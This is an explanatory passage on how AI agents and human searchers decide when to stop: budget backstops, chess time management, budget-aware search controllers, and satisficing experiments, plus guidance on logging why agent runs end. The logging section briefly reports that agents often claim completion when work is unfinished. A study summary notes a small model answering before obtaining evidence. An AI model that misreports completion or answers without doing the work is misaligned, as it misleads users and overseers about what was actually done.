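Letting one more attempt finish can make the final answer worse. When the controller chose the answer with the highest model confidence instead of the most common one, the extra attempt corrected 14 of 2,400 low-effort results at a cap of 32,000 and made 31 correct ones wrong.

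### Forcing an answer before the budget is gone

A harness with a hard cap can avoid returning nothing by using a backstop, which makes the agent answer while it still has enough budget to do so.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes BAVT, a search agent that explores several lines of inquiry and scores each by how close it seems to an answer. If the agent has no answer and has either used all its tool calls or has less than a set fraction of its tokens left, the harness picks the highest-scoring line and tells the model to answer from the evidence it already has.

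The designer has to leave room for both the answer and the step before it. If a step can use up to 200 tokens and an answer up to 100, the harness should begin another step only when at least 300 tokens remain. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, that means reserving 30%.

Letting a model run until it hits the cap and then searching its unfinished text for an answer would rarely work. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* examined attempts cut off by a strict 4,000-token cap and found a complete answer in only 1.8% of the low-effort ones and 6.4% of the high-effort ones.

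A backstop suits tasks where a wrong answer is no worse than none. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the harness should force an answer only when that answer is probably right. Otherwise it should return the work labeled as unfinished.

BAVT also narrows its search as the budget shrinks. The chance of continuing with a line is proportional to its score raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of the budget that remains. If two lines have scores of 8 and 4, the agent chooses the higher-scoring one 67% of the time with the full budget, 80% with half left and 94% with a quarter left.

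In tests with gpt-oss-20b on four question sets, this narrowing raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 30.9% to 38.8%. With 5 tool calls, BAVT got 33.8% right, about the same as a majority vote over independent attempts with 20 calls (33.4%). BAVT normally keeps searching after it has found an answer and stops when the budget runs out.

### Dividing a budget among many decisions

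A chess engine has one clock for a whole game and must divide the time among its moves, usually without knowing how many there will be. It can use time saved on one move for later ones, but time left at the end has no use. *PR1195*, a note by the developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero, therefore sets the aim of using all the time by the end of the game.

Stockfish, another engine, sets a target time and a maximum time for each move. In one version of its code, the target for a game without a fixed number of moves is roughly this share of the time left:

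0.012 + 0.0039 × (p + 3)^0.45

Here p is the number of moves the two players have made in total. The maximum is (4 + p/12) times the target, capped at 7 times. Stockfish also never budgets more than 80% of the time on its clock for one move.

The table applies these formulas to a ten-minute game in which Stockfish plays White and uses exactly its target time on every move. The figures leave out small adjustments, such as an allowance for delays.

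| Stockfish's move | Time left | Share | Target | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 600 s | 1.8% | 11 s | 44 s |
| 16th | 408 s | 3.1% | 13 s | 82 s |
| 31st | 243 s | 3.7% | 9 s | 63 s |

The target rises after the opening and falls later, even though the share keeps growing. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* reports that the chess programmer Robert Hyatt saw a similar pattern in grandmasters, who play standard openings quickly, think longest just afterwards, and then speed up. Stockfish still uses this approach. *Dev Builds » 20260904-1042* (Nurnberg, 2026) describes a correction to its code involving a target set as a share of the time left.

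Engines adjust the target while they search. A typical engine searches to a certain depth, records its preferred move, and then searches one level deeper. *Time Management and Move Selection* (Steve and Odom, 2018), an online discussion among chess programmers, considers a rule that shortens the target each time a deeper search confirms the preferred move. When the preferred move changes, the engine restores or lengthens the target.

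Suppose the target is 12 seconds and each confirmation shortens it by 10%. After four confirmations in a row, the target is 7.9 seconds. If the fifth search prefers a different move, the target goes back to at least 12 seconds, and further changes can extend it up to the maximum.

Stockfish multiplies its target time by several factors during a search, and in rare cases the result could exceed the maximum, so the maximum needs its own check. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025) describes a correction that compares the time used with the maximum at each new depth.

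Ending a chess search early when the preferred move stays the same is like ending a language model's reasoning when its provisional answers agree. The language model rule often stopped models on a wrong answer. The chess rule is more cautious because one confirmation shortens the target only a little.

An agent with 400 tool calls for 40 questions could divide its budget in a similar way. Its target for each question would be the calls left divided by the questions left, and its maximum might be four times the target. The target would start at 10 calls. If the first ten questions take 5 calls each, 350 calls remain for 30 questions, and the target rises to almost 12. If unused calls save the user money, though, the agent has no reason to try to use them all.

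### Scoring searching against answering

A budget can also affect what an agent does next, as well as when it must stop. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, added a controller to BAVT that chooses between three actions: searching, breaking the question into parts, and answering. It goes through the same procedure at every step:

1. Estimate how useful each action would be, based on a model's assessment of progress and on signs such as missing evidence or a well-supported answer.
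2. Subtract a penalty that makes searching and breaking up the question less attractive as the budget runs low.
3. Replace any negative result with zero and divide by a figure for how much of the budget the action would use.
4. Apply fixed rules, such as blocking an answer with weak support or requiring some searching on a question with several parts.
5. Carry out the action with the highest score and deduct the calls and tokens it really used.

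Suppose searching has a usefulness of 0.5 and a cost figure of 1, while answering has a usefulness of 0.2 and a cost figure of 0.5. If the penalty for searching is 0.05, searching scores 0.45 and answering scores 0.4, so the agent searches. If the budget runs low and the penalty rises to 0.35, searching scores 0.15, so the agent answers.

This score only ranks the actions, so the agent stops when answering ranks highest. Unlike the value of computation, it doesn't show when further steps stop being worthwhile.

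The budgets in Fang and colleagues' tests were very small. The table shows average scores for the model Qwen3-32B on four sets of questions. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the answer's wording matches the expected answer. Any run that exceeded its budget counted as failed.

| Budget | Controller | BAVT | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 100 tokens | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 2 calls, 200 tokens | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
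| 2 calls, 300 tokens | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 3 calls, 500 tokens | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

BATS probably did badly with the two smallest budgets because many of its runs exceeded the token limit. With 100 more tokens and the same number of calls, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.53. At the two larger budgets, BATS did about as well as the controller. Much of the controller's advantage over BATS therefore seems to come from finishing within a tight limit. The controller's lead over BAVT, which uses the same search method, is better evidence that it chooses its actions well.

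In a separate test with 2 calls and 300 tokens, removing the penalty for a shrinking budget lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.38, slightly below BAVT's. The results also depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-122B, BATS or BAVT did better in several cases, mostly with larger budgets.

A small part of the controller's gain comes from a final stage that adjusts the wording of answers. When a question asked how many people an arena could seat, this stage changed "3,677" to "3,677 seated". Such changes can raise the score even when the agent has learned nothing more.

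### Whether agents foresee running out

Ideally, an agent would warn its user well before its budget ran out. *BAGEN* tested whether five models could do this on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, web-search questions, software repairs and the warehouse simulation. It first recorded agents working without a budget. It then replayed each run and, after every turn, asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible within the limit.

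On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Even so, the policy described earlier, which stopped a run at the first prediction of failure, saved a useful share of the tokens in failed runs.

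Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at these forecasts. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, but its ranges contained the true figure 36.5% of the time.

Training helped more with predicting success than with estimating the remaining need. On the puzzle, it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting success from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of the model's ranges for the remaining need that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%. Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score on another.

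A harness can make its own simple forecast if it knows how long the task will last. If a warehouse agent has spent 30,000 dollars in 4 of its 12 turns, it will spend another 60,000 in the remaining 8 at the same rate. For money, this calculation was often as accurate as the models' estimates, though the models usually forecast storage space more accurately.

The researchers questioned the models during a replay, so agents that track their budget while working may notice trouble sooner. Until there is evidence that they do, users shouldn't take the lack of a warning as a sign that an agent will finish in time.

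### Capping a model's thinking

A limit on steps or tool calls doesn't stop a reasoning model from writing thousands of tokens before its next action. *s1*, a 2025 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, introduced budget forcing to control the length of this thinking from outside.

The harness ends the thinking by inserting the marker that normally closes it, which forces the model to answer. It prolongs the thinking by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait" in its place, which often leads the model to check its work. Prolonging the thinking this way raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 57% on problems from a 2024 maths competition. The gains eventually levelled off, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

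Forced ending is a hard cap that uses an unfinished attempt to produce an answer, whereas the strict rule in the maths audit discards the attempt.

Liu and colleagues adapted forced continuation to search agents. Whenever an agent proposed an answer, the harness prompted it with a reminder that it still had budget left and should consult other sources. This continued until the agent declined to use a tool five times in a row. Plain agents improved at first and then levelled off, while agents with Budget Tracker kept improving.

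Later methods give the model more control over the length. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow a length given in its instructions. Some commercial models also accept a thinking budget as a setting. Liu and colleagues set it to 1,024 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned thinking off in Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting it to zero.

Whichever method a designer uses, the limit should cover both the thinking and the answer, because a model that is forced to stop thinking may continue reasoning in its answer.

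## Which observations separate satisficing from other stopping rules

An agent that stops early may have met its standard, judged that searching further wasn't worthwhile, or reached a limit. Observers often see only the agent's final choices, and they can't tell from those alone why it stopped.

### Why final choices are not enough

Suppose a booking agent chooses between flights that differ only in price. Flight A costs 90 euros, B costs 110 and C costs 130, and on any day only two of them have seats left. The agent books A over B, B over C, and C over A.

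An agent that accepts any fare up to 150 euros could make all of these choices, even though they seem to show that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It only has to look at A first on the first day, B first on the second and C first on the third. An observer can explain any set of choices this way by assuming that every option was good enough and that the agent looked first at the one it took.

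Sensible choices are just as hard to interpret. An agent that books the cheaper flight every time may have compared both fares. It may instead accept any fare below 100 euros and compare the two flights only when neither qualifies. Or it may accept any fare up to 150 euros and have seen the cheaper flight first by luck.

Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, conclude that final choices alone can't test satisficing. Knowing the order of search makes a test possible. Suppose a log shows that the agent looked at fare A, then at fare C, which was more expensive, and booked C. No price limit explains that choice. Any limit that C meets, A meets too, so the agent would have stopped at A. If neither fare met the limit, the agent would have booked A because it was cheaper.

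An observer who knows the order in which an agent looked at its options can also estimate its standard. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) treats each look as a chance to accept. If an agent looking at each of three options in turn has a 30% chance of accepting the first, 60% the second and 50% the third, it takes the first 30% of the time, the second 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time and the third 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 14% of the time. The estimated standard is the one that makes the recorded choices most likely.

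In the remaining 14% of cases, no option is good enough, and the agent needs a fallback. Sandorf and colleagues consider four fallbacks: taking the best option, declining them all, taking the last one, and picking at random. The observer has to assume one of these, and a wrong assumption can distort the estimate. For example, an agent that takes the last option because none are left can look as if that option had met its standard.

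### What four searchers would do

The table compares four searchers who can all return to options they have already seen.

| Searcher | A good option moves to the front | Each look costs more | The deadline moves | Option taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed standard | stops sooner | no change | no change, unless the search reaches the deadline | the last seen |
| Weighs cost against benefit | stops sooner | accepts less and stops sooner | no change, unless the search reaches the deadline | the last seen |
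| Wants the best but is cut off | no change | no change | stops at the new deadline | the best seen |
| Stops by its own clock | no change | no change | no change, unless the deadline comes first | the best seen |

The last column applies only to searches that end before the searcher runs out of options or time. If either runs out, all four searchers take the best option they have seen.

A searcher that sets its own limit in advance on how many options to examine may take costs into account when setting it. If option values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best number to plan is six when each look costs 0.02 and three when each costs 0.08. So examining fewer options when the cost rises doesn't prove that a searcher evaluates each option as it finds it. The observer also has to check that finding a good option ends the search.

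As in the hotel example, a fixed standard and a calculated one can produce identical behavior until it becomes easier or harder to check another option. Changing the mix of options can also distinguish them. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on sampling answers from language models, notes that the ideal threshold is higher when the distribution has a longer upper tail. If an experimenter adds a few rare but excellent options and tells the searcher, one that calculates its threshold should hold out for a better option.

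Satisficing is harder to tell apart from calculated search when the satisficer's standard adapts. A satisficer that lowers its standard after several options fall short will settle for less in a poor market, just as a calculating searcher would. Timing may separate them, because a calculating searcher can respond to an announced change from the first look, while an adaptive satisficer must first see some options fall short. But a calculating searcher that has to learn the odds also changes gradually, so the test works best when the experimenter states the new costs and odds in advance.

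The searcher's beliefs also matter. If values run from 0 to 1 and each look reduces the payoff by 0.08, the ideal threshold is 0.6. For a searcher who believes that values run from 0 to about 1.25, the ideal threshold is 0.8, even though holding out for 0.8 appears to reflect a fixed standard. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) proves more generally that every reservation value within a certain range is ideal under some belief the searcher could reasonably hold.

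### Recording provisional choices

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) got around the identification problem by recording how people's choices changed during the search. Students at New York University chose among amounts of money written in words as sums, such as "seven plus three minus two". Each sum contained three or seven additions and subtractions, and each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 sums.

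The researchers knew what every option was worth, so they could tell when a student had missed the best one. The students had to do some arithmetic to work out what each option was worth. They had seen a graph of how the amounts were distributed, with an average of about 4 dollars and a maximum of 35.

In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students took as long as they liked and only their final choices counted. They missed the best sum in 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the largest amount available.

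In another version, 76 students had up to two minutes per round and could change their selection at any time. Their pay depended on the sum they had selected at a random moment that was revealed only after the round, so they had a reason to keep the best sum they had found selected throughout. Economists call the resulting record of provisional choices "choice process data."

Someone who looks at sums one at a time and remembers the best should switch only to larger ones. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches fit this pattern. The researchers based their estimates on the 68 students whose switches were clearly more orderly than chance.

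The researchers then looked for a level at which these students stopped searching. A student who switched to another sum had kept searching after finding the earlier one. A final selection is harder to interpret, because a student who has already found the best sum on the screen will never switch again, however long they keep looking. The researchers therefore counted a final selection as a stop only if the student submitted it before time ran out and the screen still contained a better sum. For each of the six conditions, they estimated the standard that best explained when students stopped and when they continued, allowing for random error.

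| Sums on screen | Operations per sum | Missed the best sum | Estimated standard | Decisions that fit the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 | 87% |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 | 78% |

Choosing at random whether to stop or continue would fit the estimated standards 50% of the time. The fit varied between students, and six of the 68 followed the standards less than half the time.

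A rule based on time explains the results poorly. Students who found a large amount with their first selection stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer. If they had stopped after a set time, both groups would have finished at about the same time.

Students might also have read every sum but made arithmetic mistakes. The typical error would have to be about $3.50, nearly as much as the average sum, to explain their choices among 40 simple sums. Even with errors that large, a simulation missed the best sum only 25% of the time, compared with 38% for the students. The simulation also switched to smaller amounts more often than the students did.

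Search order affected the results as satisficing predicts. Just over half the students searched mainly from top to bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best sum when it was far down the screen.

Students accepted less when the sums took more work to read, as they would under optimal search if they wanted to avoid the effort. But the number of options shouldn't affect the ideal standard, and the students' standards for simple sums rose from $9.54 on a screen of 10 to $15.54 on a screen of 40. Given how the amounts were distributed, the lower standard is ideal for someone who would pay about 36 cents to avoid reading another sum, and the higher one for someone who would pay about 8 cents. For both standards to be ideal, a simple sum would have to be more than four times as tiresome to read on a screen of 10 as on a screen of 40.

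The payment method also provides a test of whether searchers lowered their standard during a round. As a round went on, the moment of payment was more likely to have already passed, so further searching was less likely to increase the payment. An ideal searcher would therefore have lowered the standard. The researchers found little sign of this: 32% of the relevant comparisons between choices were inconsistent with a falling standard, against 24% with a constant one.

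Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that the students may have brought a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people often don't know what a large selection contains and so have more reason to explore it. This would put the students between the first two rows of the table of searchers, because their standards responded to the situation but not in the way a calculation would require.

Recording provisional choices also seems to have changed how people searched. Averaged over the six conditions, students missed the best sum 34% of the time in the ordinary task, 40% when that task had a two-minute limit, and 44% when the computer paid them for the option they had selected at a random moment. The time limit accounts for part of the increase, and the weaker incentive to keep searching probably accounts for the rest.

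### Choosing a snack in three seconds

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes to see the order in which they examined their options. Forty-one Caltech students, who had fasted for three hours, rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5. They then made 75 choices from screens of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds per choice, knowing they would get to eat one of the snacks they chose.

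The researchers compared three stopping rules:

- **Look at everything possible:** keep looking until every snack has been seen or time is short, then take the best.
- **Satisfice:** take the first snack whose rating reaches a certain level, or the best one seen if time runs short.
- **Mixed rule:** after each new snack, stop with a probability that rises with both the time used and the value of the best snack so far, then take the best.

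All three allow for some mistakes in the final choice. If people look at everything they can, the probability of stopping should stay near zero and then jump to 100% when they run out of time or snacks. Instead, it rose steadily. On screens with 4 snacks, it went from about zero after the first snack to 87% after the fourth, and on screens with 16, it reached 50% after the eighth.

If people satisfice, the probability that they stop searching should jump from about zero to 100% when they see a snack that meets their standard. Instead, it rose gradually with the snack's rating and never exceeded 50%, even when the researchers considered only the first two seconds.

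A gradual rise doesn't by itself rule out satisficing. If one person accepts a rating of 2 and another insists on 4, how often they stop, on average, will rise gradually with the rating even though each has a sharp standard. But a snack with the highest possible rating should satisfy them both, and people usually kept looking after seeing one, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed standard.

The mixed rule fitted best. In simulation, it came close to the students' speed, number of looks and quality of choices on the larger screens. On screens with 4 snacks, it finished about 0.3 seconds earlier than the students did.

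Effort may explain the difference from the experiment with sums. A glance at a snack took about a third of a second, so it was easy to keep looking until time ran short. Reading a long sum takes more effort, which gave those students more reason to settle.

The eye-tracking data also show a weakness in the last column of the table of searchers. Students chose the best snack they had seen 69% to 76% of the time, depending on the size of the screen. They chose it 83% of the time if they had seen it last, but only 38% if they had looked at four others since. An observer could mistake forgetting for satisficing, because both make people more likely to choose what they saw last.

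### Shopping for books online

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favorable to satisficing. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing Behavior* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) uses data on about 15,600 online book purchases from 2002 and 2004, and on the buyers' visits to online bookshops in the week before each purchase.

A shopper with a fixed price limit should buy from the last shop they visit, unless they have checked every shop they know. Shoppers visited more than one shop before about a quarter of purchases. They made 65% of these purchases at the last shop they visited and went back to an earlier one for the other 35%. In 45% of the returns, they hadn't yet checked every shop they had used in the past.

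Shoppers who buy from the first shop should also be more likely to have found a low price there than shoppers who go on to a second. The researchers tested this for books with known prices at both Amazon and Barnes & Noble. The first shop's price was lower or equal in 64% of purchases made after one visit and 62% of those made after two, a difference that could be due to chance. Low prices didn't discourage further searching even when the two shops' prices differed by more than 25%.

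De los Santos and colleagues concluded that the shoppers behaved more like people who decide in advance how many shops to visit. This is the fourth searcher in the table, but with a limit on shops instead of minutes.

Going back to an earlier shop is weaker evidence than not responding to prices, because a shopper who learns about prices while searching may have a good reason to return. In the 2009 version of the paper, De los Santos and colleagues describe a shopper who finds a book for 7 dollars, believes that prices run from 6 to 12 dollars, and knows five shops. Another visit should save about 8 cents on average. If the next shop is more expensive, the expected saving from a further visit falls to about 7 cents. A shopper whose visits cost between 7 and 8 cents each would therefore try one more shop and then go back, so learning can explain a return in this way, but only for a narrow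 range of costs.

The price test has two weaknesses. The browsing records contained only the price each shopper paid, so for other shops the researchers used the price in the most recent recorded sale of the same book, which was on average 11 days old. Shoppers also cared about more than price, since over a third of those who visited several shops didn't buy from the cheapest. To allow for this, the researchers compared each shop's price with its usual price for the same book, and again found no effect on further searching.

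Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, warns that the data have little statistical power, so a test could miss a real effect. The data may also leave out the early part of a search. *Returns to Consumer Search*, a study of eBay shoppers, points out that visits to bookshops capture only the end of a search. Someone may spend days choosing a book before comparing prices, and could satisfice over titles but not over shops.

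### Paying to open boxes

*Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall* (Bhatia, He and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested people in almost exactly the situation for which a reservation value is ideal. In these experiments, 92 people searched for gems in 35 closed boxes. They knew that each box held between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Opening a box cost between 1 and 50 gems, depending on the round, and participants could choose any box they had already opened.

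An ideal searcher would hold out for 958 gems when a look costs 1 gem, 866 when it costs 10, and 700 when it costs 50.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Ideal searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average boxes opened | 3.9 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Average gems after costs | 783 | 773 | 863 |
| Rounds that ended too soon | 53% | 60% | 0% |
| Rounds that went on too long | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Even so, people seemed to be using some threshold. In 86% of rounds, they took the last box they had opened. If they had decided in advance to open about four boxes and take the best, the last one would have been the best only about a quarter of the time.

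They also adjusted their thresholds to the cost of looking, opening more boxes when it was low. A model with the same threshold at every cost best described only 7% of participants in the first experiment and 2% in the second. Most people therefore behaved more like the searcher who weighs cost against benefit, but they set lower thresholds than that calculation gives.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the low standards to dislike of risk, the mental effort of searching, and mistakes. A model of optimal search that includes these factors can account for the behavior. This is weaker evidence for optimal search than the response to cost, because the researchers estimated each person's dislike of risk and effort from the same choices they wanted to explain.

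Mistakes alone can make a searcher's standard look much lower than it is if someone estimates it only from accepted options and doesn't allow for those mistakes. Suppose a searcher wants at least 900 gems but wrongly accepts or rejects a quarter of the boxes they open. Only one box in nine holds that many gems, so most of the mistakes are acceptances of poor boxes. The accepted box then holds about 620 gems on average.

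### What variation in choices can reveal

*Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) shows how to test for satisficing when the observer has no record of the search but can see the same choice many times.

Their test assumes that the agent's preferences and standard stay the same while the order of search varies at random, that its preferences have no ties, and that it sometimes looks first at each available option. If an option meets the standard, the agent will then sometimes choose it from every set that contains it, because the agent takes it whenever it comes first. The agent will never choose an option below the standard when a good enough one is available. If nothing meets the standard, the agent looks at everything and always takes the best.

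This gives two conditions. Choices may vary only among options that the agent sometimes chooses from every set in which they appear. All other choices must fit a consistent ranking. The table shows how often two agents choose each of three restaurants. The second agent follows an example from the paper.

| Available | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 60%, B 40% | A 100% |
| A and C | A 100% | A 100% |
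| B and C | B 100% | B 50%, C 50% |
| A, B and C | A 55%, B 45% | A 100% |

The first agent passes because A and B meet its standard, C doesn't, and the order of search determines whether it takes A or B. The second agent fails. When only B and C are available, it sometimes takes B and sometimes C, so both must meet its standard. But then it should take B over A whenever it looks at B first, and it never does.

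Aguiar and colleagues prove that without the assumption about the order of search, any pattern of choices fits satisficing, for the same reason as in the flight example.

Even with the assumption, the test is easy to pass. An agent that always takes the best option passes, because that may be the only one that meets its standard. An agent that takes each option in every set some of the time also passes, because all of them may be good enough. And an agent that compares all three restaurants, likes A and B equally best, and picks between them at random behaves just like the first agent. The test can therefore rule out this version of satisficing but can't confirm it.

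### Measuring a software agent

Most of these measurements are easier to take on a software agent than on a person.

| Measurement | How to take it on a software agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Order of search | log the pages it opens and the files it reads | one page can show many options |
| Provisional choice | copy the run after each step and ask the copy for its best answer so far | the question may prompt a choice the agent hadn't made |
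| Value of each option | build tasks in which the experimenter knows every value | the agent may care about something else |
| Variation in choices | shuffle the options and repeat the task | the model's own randomness adds variation |
| Response to cost | change the stated price of a look | the agent may ignore a price that it doesn't really pay |

A log of page visits is more precise than the bookshop data because it can include the price shown on every page. To make the log comparable to eye-tracking, the harness should reveal one option at a time. If a single results page lists 20 hotels with their prices, the agent has seen all 20 at once, and we can't tell from the log which ones it considered. Even when the agent opens a page, the log is only evidence that it could have read the page.

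Asking for provisional choices in a copy of the run avoids interrupting the original. *BAGEN* used a similar method, replaying recorded runs to ask models how much more budget they would need. Paying for the choice held at a random moment, as Caplin, Dean and Martin did, would be a poor substitute. An agent that knows the harness may take its current answer at any time has less reason to continue, so the method could change the stopping rule it is meant to reveal.

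Shuffling the options is a simple test, but order can affect choices for reasons other than satisficing. In shopping tests in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano was 90 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it came first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. When the products were matched, 13 of 17 models responded to order, and they typically favored the one they had viewed second. Satisficing doesn't explain that preference, because a satisficer takes the first product if both meet its standard and has no reason to prefer the second if neither does. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying* (2025) found that position still affected shopping agents' choices when their instructions said to ignore it.

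To tell a search effect from a preference for certain positions, the experimenter can check whether the agent left later options unopened. The experimenter can also make options harder to inspect, which should strengthen an order effect that comes from searching. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) describes an experiment in which this happened with people.

The test based on variation in choices suits software agents because an experimenter can repeat a task hundreds of times without the agent remembering earlier attempts. If the harness also controls which option the agent sees first, the experimenter doesn't have to assume that each option sometimes comes first. Testing every pair and every group of three is enough to show which of five options meet the standard. That makes 20 sets, or 2,000 runs at 100 runs per set. An option that is never chosen in 100 runs could still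 have up to about a 3% chance of being chosen, so a few unexpected choices shouldn't decide the result.

The experimenter should also repeat some runs with the options in the same order. A language model's output is usually partly random, so its choice may differ even when nothing about the search has changed. Because the test assumes that all variation comes from the order of search, this randomness could lead the experimenter to wrongly reject satisficing.

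An experimenter who controls what an agent finds can test whether good finds end the search, particularly by comparing runs that have used the same amount of time. The result can depend on the instructions. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the small model Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, whatever its searches had returned. When a source failed three times and then recovered, the model answered before getting any real result on 55% of questions. An observer who saw only the shorter searches could conclude that the agent had lowered its standard, when its decision to stop no longer depended on what it found.

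## Recording what ended each run

To judge why an agent stopped, an observer needs a record of how each run ended as well as what the agent found. Optimisation solvers offer a good model. These programs search for the best solution to a mathematical problem, such as finding the cheapest set of delivery routes. Like an agent, a solver may stop because its solution is good enough or because it has run out of time, and it reports which.

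### What a solver reports

The solver Gurobi gives every run a status code. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, a page of its manual, lists 17 codes, including these:

| Kind of ending | Codes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard met | OPTIMAL | the solution is the best possible, within a tolerance |
| Standard met | USER_OBJ_LIMIT, SOLUTION_LIMIT | the solver reached a target value or number of solutions set by the user |
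| Task impossible | INFEASIBLE | the solver proved that no solution exists |
| Limit reached | TIME_LIMIT, WORK_LIMIT, NODE_LIMIT, MEM_LIMIT | time, work, search steps or memory ran out |
| Interruption | INTERRUPTED | the user stopped the run |
| Technical failure | NUMERIC | rounding or similar problems made it impossible to continue |

The tolerance is a standard of good enough. When minimizing, the solver tracks the value of its best solution so far and a lower bound that no solution can beat. The gap is the difference between the two, divided by the value of the best solution. The solver stops and reports OPTIMAL when the gap falls below the tolerance, which is 0.01% by default, according to Gurobi's *MIPGap*.

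The table shows part of an example log from Gurobi's *MIP Logging*.

| Time | Best cost so far | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 157,344.6 | 38,893.9 | 75.3% |
| 0 s | 41,203.6 | 38,893.9 | 5.61% |
| 0 s | 40,005.1 | 38,923.3 | 2.70% |
| 0 s | 40,005.1 | 39,008.9 | 2.49% |
| 4.80 s | 40,005.1 | 40,005.1 | 0% |

The solver found its final solution almost immediately and spent most of the 4.8 seconds proving that no better one existed. With a tolerance of 3%, it would have stopped at the third line and reported OPTIMAL. If a short time limit had stopped it at the fourth line, it would have reported TIME_LIMIT. The solution would have been the same in all three cases, so a user needs the status, the tolerance and the gap to tell them apart.

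A run can also end with a gap well below its tolerance, because the gap often falls in jumps, as Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* points out. Similarly, an agent that stops with a score of 97 may have had a standard of only 90.

Even a run that hits a limit can leave a useful record. *Gurobi reports UNKNOWN_RESULT_STATUS when Solution count = 10*, a post on a forum for users of the Julia programming language, includes the record of a run that stopped at its 120-second time limit with a gap of 0.18%. The gap was larger than the default tolerance, but the user knows that no solution could improve the result by more than 0.18%.

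The manual also explains why users should record both the limit and the amount used. A run can exceed its limit because the solver doesn't check continuously and may need to finish some calculations before it stops. The same time limit can also stop repeated runs at different points. Gurobi's *WorkLimit* describes a limit on units of computation instead, which stops repeated runs on the same hardware and settings at exactly the same point.

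### What to log for an agent

An agent rarely has anything like the solver's lower bound, because it usually can't prove how good the best possible answer is. Its harness can still log most of the same information. The example below is for an agent repairing a program that has to pass 40 tests.

| What to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or what ended the run | the agent |
| The reason the agent gave | "all tests pass" |
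| The standard and the last measurement | 40 tests required, 40 passed at step 31 |
| Step limit | told 50, enforced 60, used 33 |
| Token limit | not told, enforced 2 million, used 0.7 million |
| Best result so far at each step | 12 tests from step 9, 31 from step 17, 40 from step 31 |
| Errors and restarts | one failed tool call at step 22, no restarts |

The agent's stated reason for stopping needs its own entry because agents often report completion when the work is unfinished. The harness should record every limit, even those the run didn't reach, because an agent that knows about a limit may pace itself by it. This includes any maximum length for each reply, since a reply cut off at that length can otherwise look like a decision to stop.

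The best result at each step shows what the user would have received if the harness had stopped the run earlier. In the example, a limit of 20 steps would have left the agent with 31 passing tests. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under the shorter limit, which is more plausible if it didn't know about the limit.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to interpret an ending without a record of what caused it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail completely. They then started to write less, although most were far below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of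 a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning, but it could also look as if the models were giving up.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the length of the answers could explain the failures. Listing one move takes about 10 tokens, and the Apple researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

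| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

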